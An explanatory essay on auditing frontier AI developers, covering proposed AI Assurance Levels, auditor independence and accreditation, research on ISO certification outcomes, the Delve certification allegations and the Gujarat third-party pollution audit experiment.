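Miles Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous work by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Brundage works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits, and the contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, all of which could gain work from the proposal. Most of the contributors do not necessarily endorse every part of it.

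They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because a correct finding about one part can give a false impression of the rest. An auditor might correctly conclude that Larkfield's public assistant refuses to discuss viruses, even though a version for its own researchers answers freely. Larkfield might also change a filter the day after the test. Its public service might be secure even though a thief could easily copy the model's files from the training computers.

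The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. The Larkfield examples in the table are invented, and the dates are estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time and approximate cost | Access | What an auditor might catch at Larkfield | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with some filters on or off; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff | The model clearly helps novices, although Larkfield says it does not | Already |
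| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | Larkfield ran the exercise three times and reported only the lowest result | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, the training data and internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Larkfield trained a second, more capable model without telling anyone | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment |
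| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, checks on hardware, and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Managers falsified the records of that training run | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly has to believe what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can catch carelessness, but still assumes the company is not actively deceiving anyone. AAL-3 should uncover most concealment. AAL-4 is for cases such as an AI agreement between the United States and China, where even a well-funded attempt to cheat has to fail.

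Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable, and counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples of AAL-1 work. They concede that some professions would not call such work an audit.

OpenAI's pilots offer a rough check on the dates. Apollo's four months inside the company are long enough for AAL-2, but Apollo is studying only one kind of risk, while AAL-2 requires interviews with staff in safety, security, policy and product. This suggests developers and evaluators had reached only parts of AAL-2 by the end of 2026. AAL-3 includes continuous access to internal communications about safety, and OpenAI's evaluators cannot yet read its Slack, so early 2027 looks much too optimistic for AAL-3.

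Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle than money. An AAL-2 audit costs $1 million, a tiny share of a large developer's revenue, but leaking a model's files or its answers about pathogens would be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, and that only part of the team see some of the sensitive material. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may do.

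They also want audit conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change. Each audit would state which version of the model and which safeguards it covered, and a major change would suspend or downgrade the result until an auditor had looked again. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, by contrast, can remain valid across several models.

Even an AAL-4 audit would not by itself make Larkfield's 50-point limit stricter. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a company with industry best practice as well as with its own policies, so an auditor could criticise the limit. But they acknowledge that there are no agreed detailed criteria for these audits yet.

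### Keeping auditors independent and checking their work

Auditors who do not depend on one developer are unusually hard to find in such a small industry. In other fields, according to Brundage and colleagues, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees may threaten the firm's independence. If a specialist firm audited all six signatories of the accord for equal fees and had no other work, each would provide about 17%. The firm would need at least seven equal clients to keep each below 15%, and at least 11 to keep each below 10%. It could also take on work outside frontier AI, or regulators could set a higher threshold for this industry, which would allow auditors to depend more on each client.

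Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the companies they audit and require others on the team to disclose theirs. People who move between developers and auditors would have to go through a cooling-off period. Because experts are scarce, a recent employee of a developer might still do a specific technical task under someone else's direction. These rules would be stricter than the Illinois law, which requires disclosure of conflicts but has no cooling-off period.

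The method of payment is harder to fix, because even an auditor whose fee does not depend on the result hopes to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues called for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors. The accord's deadline for hiring auditors is also the end of 2026.

Auditors may also fear lawsuits from the companies they criticise. A lawsuit could ruin a small evaluator whose honest report caused a developer's share price to fall. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow recognised practice. They warn against making this protection so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor would be liable for harm.

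They propose a tiered accreditation programme to establish competence. Everyone in the basic tier would have to understand AI systems, audit methods and professional ethics. Specialists could earn further endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and testing for dangerous capabilities, adding skills that ISO/IEC 42006 does not require. Organisations could earn accreditation through their qualified staff and quality management. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, so a university virologist could help with Larkfield's exercise without first training as an auditor.

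A separate oversight body would audit the auditors, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit American public companies. It could have a second team repeat an audit with the same access and then compare the two teams' conclusions. It could also withdraw a poor auditor's credentials. Governments would approve its standards, and several could share the power to appoint its board.

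The plan's weakness is that it makes no one in particular responsible for starting it. Brundage and colleagues assign the accreditation programme to the "AI evaluation ecosystem", and the oversight body would probably need legislation. It would be quicker for ISO and IEC to amend their rules for certifiers to require technical testing skills, which ANAB and UKAS could then enforce through their existing inspections. Evaluators might object that an ISO/IEC committee would take years to agree on what those skills are.

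Britain has treated the shortage of auditors as a question of economic growth. In its 2025 roadmap, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology forecast that the country's AI assurance market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035, more than 18 times its 2024 value, if the government removed barriers to AI adoption. That government left office in 2026, so its successor will have to decide how much of the plan to carry out.

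The forecast covers all AI assurance, most of which is unrelated to frontier models, and implies growth of about 30% a year. If the workforce grew at the same rate, more than half of its members would have joined within the previous three years, even if nobody left. Customers would then need a way to tell experienced auditors from beginners.

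## What certification and audits achieved in other industries

Even an experienced auditor will achieve little if the client treats the certificate as paperwork, or if the auditor softens bad findings to keep the contract. Frontier developers have held ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for only about two years, too short a time to show whether the certificates change anything. Factories have used similar standards and hired their own auditors since the 1990s, and researchers have studied the results of both.

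### Whether certified factories behave better

ISO 14001, the environmental management standard launched in 1996, is closely related to ISO/IEC 42001. It requires a factory to review its practices, assign responsibilities and plan how to correct problems, and ISO strongly encourages outside audits. The factory can keep its certificate without showing that it breaks the law less often, much as the hypothetical lab Larkfield could keep its certificate with a limit of 50 points.

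A simple comparison of certified and uncertified factories would be misleading, because those that seek certification may already be better run. Suppose well-run factories break pollution rules in 5% of months and badly run ones in 15%, and only the well-run ones seek certificates. The certified group would break the rules a third as often even if certification changed nothing. *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* argues that this selection problem has helped to make voluntary programmes look more effective than they are.

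Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, tried to separate the effect of certification from differences between the facilities that seek it and those that don't. They studied 3,709 American facilities covered by clean-air laws, of which 151 had ISO 14001 certificates by the end of 2001. They adjusted the comparison for how likely each facility was to seek a certificate, given its size, emissions, past violations and other characteristics. Certification reduced the time a facility spent out of compliance in 2000 and 2001 by 7.7 percentage points, or nearly two months out of 24. That is a large reduction, since the average facility was out of compliance 11.4% of the time, but the estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 points.

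In another paper, *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash found that certified facilities also cut their emissions more than others did. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, which covered thousands of American factories, found that cleaner companies were more likely to adopt ISO 14001 and that adopting it led them to improve further. Earlier studies of programmes without independent verification had been much less encouraging. One of these, the American chemical industry's Responsible Care, may be a useful warning for AI. The industry's trade association required its members to follow this management programme, but according to research that Potoski and Prakash cite, it did not appear to reduce their pollution.

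Other researchers have found weaker effects of ISO 14001, or none. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found no significant difference in environmental performance between certified and uncertified facilities overall. Only the certified facilities that implemented the standard well did better than uncertified ones. A customer who saw only the certificate could not tell how well a facility had implemented the standard. At Larkfield, poor implementation might mean that staff filled in the risk assessment after managers had decided to launch. The finding does not prove that good implementation caused the better results, because managers who take a standard seriously may run cleaner factories anyway.

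The effect may also be limited to certain factories. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (*ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*) found that certification reduced on-site toxic releases only in the top 10% of American transport-equipment plants, and did not reduce off-site releases. Arimura, Darnall and colleagues (*The effect of ISO 14001 on environmental performance*, 2016) conclude that results vary by country and type of pollution. They also warn that the usual statistical corrections for selection may be inadequate, which is a reason for caution about the favourable studies too.

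How well a standard works seems to depend heavily on the law behind it. In *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (2014), Potoski and Prakash found that ISO 14001's effectiveness depends on how strict a country's own regulations are. In *Motivating without Mandates*, Coglianese and Nash reviewed research on voluntary environmental programmes and concluded that the best ones rely on community pressure and the threat of regulation. Where studies find an effect, it is generally small.

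Legislators can also make the management process compulsory. In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to review how they used toxic chemicals and to set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* compared about 31,000 factories and found a measurable improvement in environmental performance where such laws applied. Selection bias is less of a problem because the factories did not volunteer. California's SB 53 similarly makes each developer write and follow its own framework, so the study modestly supports that approach.

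A factory that wastes fewer chemicals may save money, so a management review can reveal changes that managers are happy to make. AI safety often lacks this advantage. Larkfield's review, for example, might reveal that it should delay a profitable model.

### Quality and security certificates

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, with similar companies that did not, in a sample of nearly 1,000 in California. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment and payrolls grew faster, according to the working-paper version. Matching similar companies removes the differences that researchers can observe, but a company might seek a certificate because its managers already expect to win larger customers. The study also measures benefits to companies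 and their employees, not to the public, and an AI developer could grow quickly while exposing the public to more risk.

ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, is more relevant to protecting a model's files from theft. But research on it has mainly examined why companies seek certificates, according to *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, 2026). A few studies have examined how investors react. Two, covering 32 and 25 companies, found no benefit to share prices, while another, covering 111 announcements, found a positive reaction. Share prices reflect what investors believe about a company's security, so they are weak evidence of whether anyone can break in.

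Security breaches are hard to count because companies often hide them. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) uses 213 reported breaches at 184 listed American companies, but cites industry estimates that the true number of breaches is 3 to 30 times the number reported. If certified companies detect and report more breaches, they could look less secure than companies that don't notice theirs. Databases of AI incidents have the same weakness.

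Certifiers sometimes draw stronger conclusions than such data support. PECB's *No ISO 27001 Certified Companies Among Largest Data Breaches 2014-2015* presents the absence of certified companies as a reason to get certified. If one large company in ten were certified and certification had no effect, there would still be about a 35% chance that none of the ten largest breaches occurred at a certified company. PECB, which sells certification, also does not consider that more careful companies may be more likely to seek it.

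A certificate can benefit a company even if it does not prevent breaches. In an online experiment with 202 participants, *The Effects of ISO 27001 Certificate and CSR Performance on Investors' Responses* found that investors reacted less negatively to a breach when an independent body had certified the company. That reaction may be fair if the certificate shows that the company took reasonable care, but otherwise the certificate partly protects the company from the consequences of its own carelessness.

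Demanding tests of the product itself do not guarantee security either. Certification of security products, such as encryption hardware, can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and *sec-certs* (2023) notes that researchers have still found critical vulnerabilities in products certified at high assurance levels. These failures do not show that certified products are less secure than others.

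### The accusations against Delve

A dispute began in March 2026 over whether some security certificates were backed by any real evidence. Delve, an American start-up, uses AI agents to collect evidence and prepare companies for audits. It said in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 customers in over 50 countries, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. In *Delve*, the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026) accused the company of faking evidence, writing auditors' conclusions for them and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. The accusations cover SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates.

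Development Corporate says the investigation found identical passages, including the same grammatical errors, in 99.8% of 494 SOC 2 reports. It also says Delve denied generating the reports. The accusations remain unproven, and identical wording alone does not prove that nobody checked the evidence, because honest auditors use templates too. Captain Compliance, which itself sells compliance services, reports in *The Delve Scandal* that the start-up investor Y Combinator asked Delve to leave its programme.

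If the allegations against Delve are true, customers who acted in good faith could suffer. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that legal liability may fall on the companies that relied on flawed certificates. California's new rule against AI auditors assessing their own work is aimed at part of this problem, but it would do little about an auditor who signed a conclusion that someone else wrote.

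### The Gujarat experiment

Much firmer evidence of false audit reports comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could cause heavy pollution to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, takes measurements and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new licence every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licences. But plants chose and paid their auditors, often less than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that auditors skipped some of them.

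The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules in 2009 and 2010 and left the others under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid, and how much | The plant, about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees (roughly $900) |
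| Second measurements | None that auditors knew to expect | Unannounced, for a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate |

Staff from engineering colleges took the second measurements, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. They measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same methods. Near the end of the experiment, they also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups.

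Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of their readings just below the limit, while the colleges found only 19% there. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

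The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings lowered the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many were still over the limit. These plants also risked the harshest penalties if an audit report was honest. When the regulator acted against plants at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off their utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for plants only slightly over the limit.

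Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new rules cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They introduced the rules as a package, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but the researchers did not randomize those payments separately. They think the rules reinforce one another. Without second measurements, for example, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still report inaccurately, and if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would attract clients. Two years was too short to show whether the colleges would eventually collude with the auditors.

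Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from finance, where research compared a credit-rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. After accounting scandals in the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created an overseer that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. But companies continued to pay their own auditors, and legislators rejected compulsory rotation of auditors even though three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported it. Gujarat's three-year limit suggests that rotation alone would not have been enough.

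### What would carry over to AI developers

A regulator could copy much of the Gujarat system. For AI, ARI has already proposed a central fund, Anthropic has proposed random assignment, and Brundage and colleagues have proposed repeat audits. But an auditor needs much longer to understand a frontier developer than to take readings at a textile plant. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in complex industries, so Larkfield might keep each assigned auditor for three years.

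Measurements are harder to repeat in AI. Suppose an auditor tests 100 novices with Larkfield's new model and 100 without it, and finds that the success rate on the virus exercise is 25 percentage points higher with the model. A second team using exactly the same method could get a result that differs from the first by more than 8 points about a third of the time, by chance alone. Even a gap of 15 points would not prove that either team had cheated. A regulator that paid auditors by accuracy would therefore often reward or punish them for luck.

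Records and automated tests are sensible places to start with repeat checks, which would work much better there. A second auditor could read the same logs to see whether Larkfield skipped a test, or rerun a set of questions on the same version of the model.

Gujarat also had legal limits for each pollutant, so an honest auditor could report that a plant was breaking the law. An honest auditor at Larkfield could apply only the company's own limit.

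The regulator's penalties were also essential, since the plants that cleaned up were those with the most to lose from an honest report. The White House accord has no penalties, but the European Commission can restrict market access, which is much closer to cutting off a factory's electricity.

Even if regulators adopted the Gujarat rules, researchers would struggle to find out whether the rules worked. If they assigned independent auditors to three of the accord's six signatories at random, and those three all did better than the others, that result would still have a 1 in 20 probability of occurring by chance. They could learn more by randomising checks within each company. If the six developers released 30 models in a year, a regulator could choose 15 releases for a surprise second audit and compare how accurately the first auditors had reported on each group. The first auditors would have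 to finish their reports before learning which releases had been chosen. They would also need to know in advance that some releases were more likely than others to get a second audit, because otherwise they would have no reason to treat the two groups differently.

Catastrophes are too rare to show whether audits work. If ten developers each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing one, the expected number over ten years would be 0.01, so a decade without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that audits had reduced the risk. Researchers would have to count more frequent problems, such as skipped tests, late incident reports and errors that a second auditor finds. A fall in those numbers would be good evidence that audits had improved the developers' processes, but it would not show how much safer the models had become.
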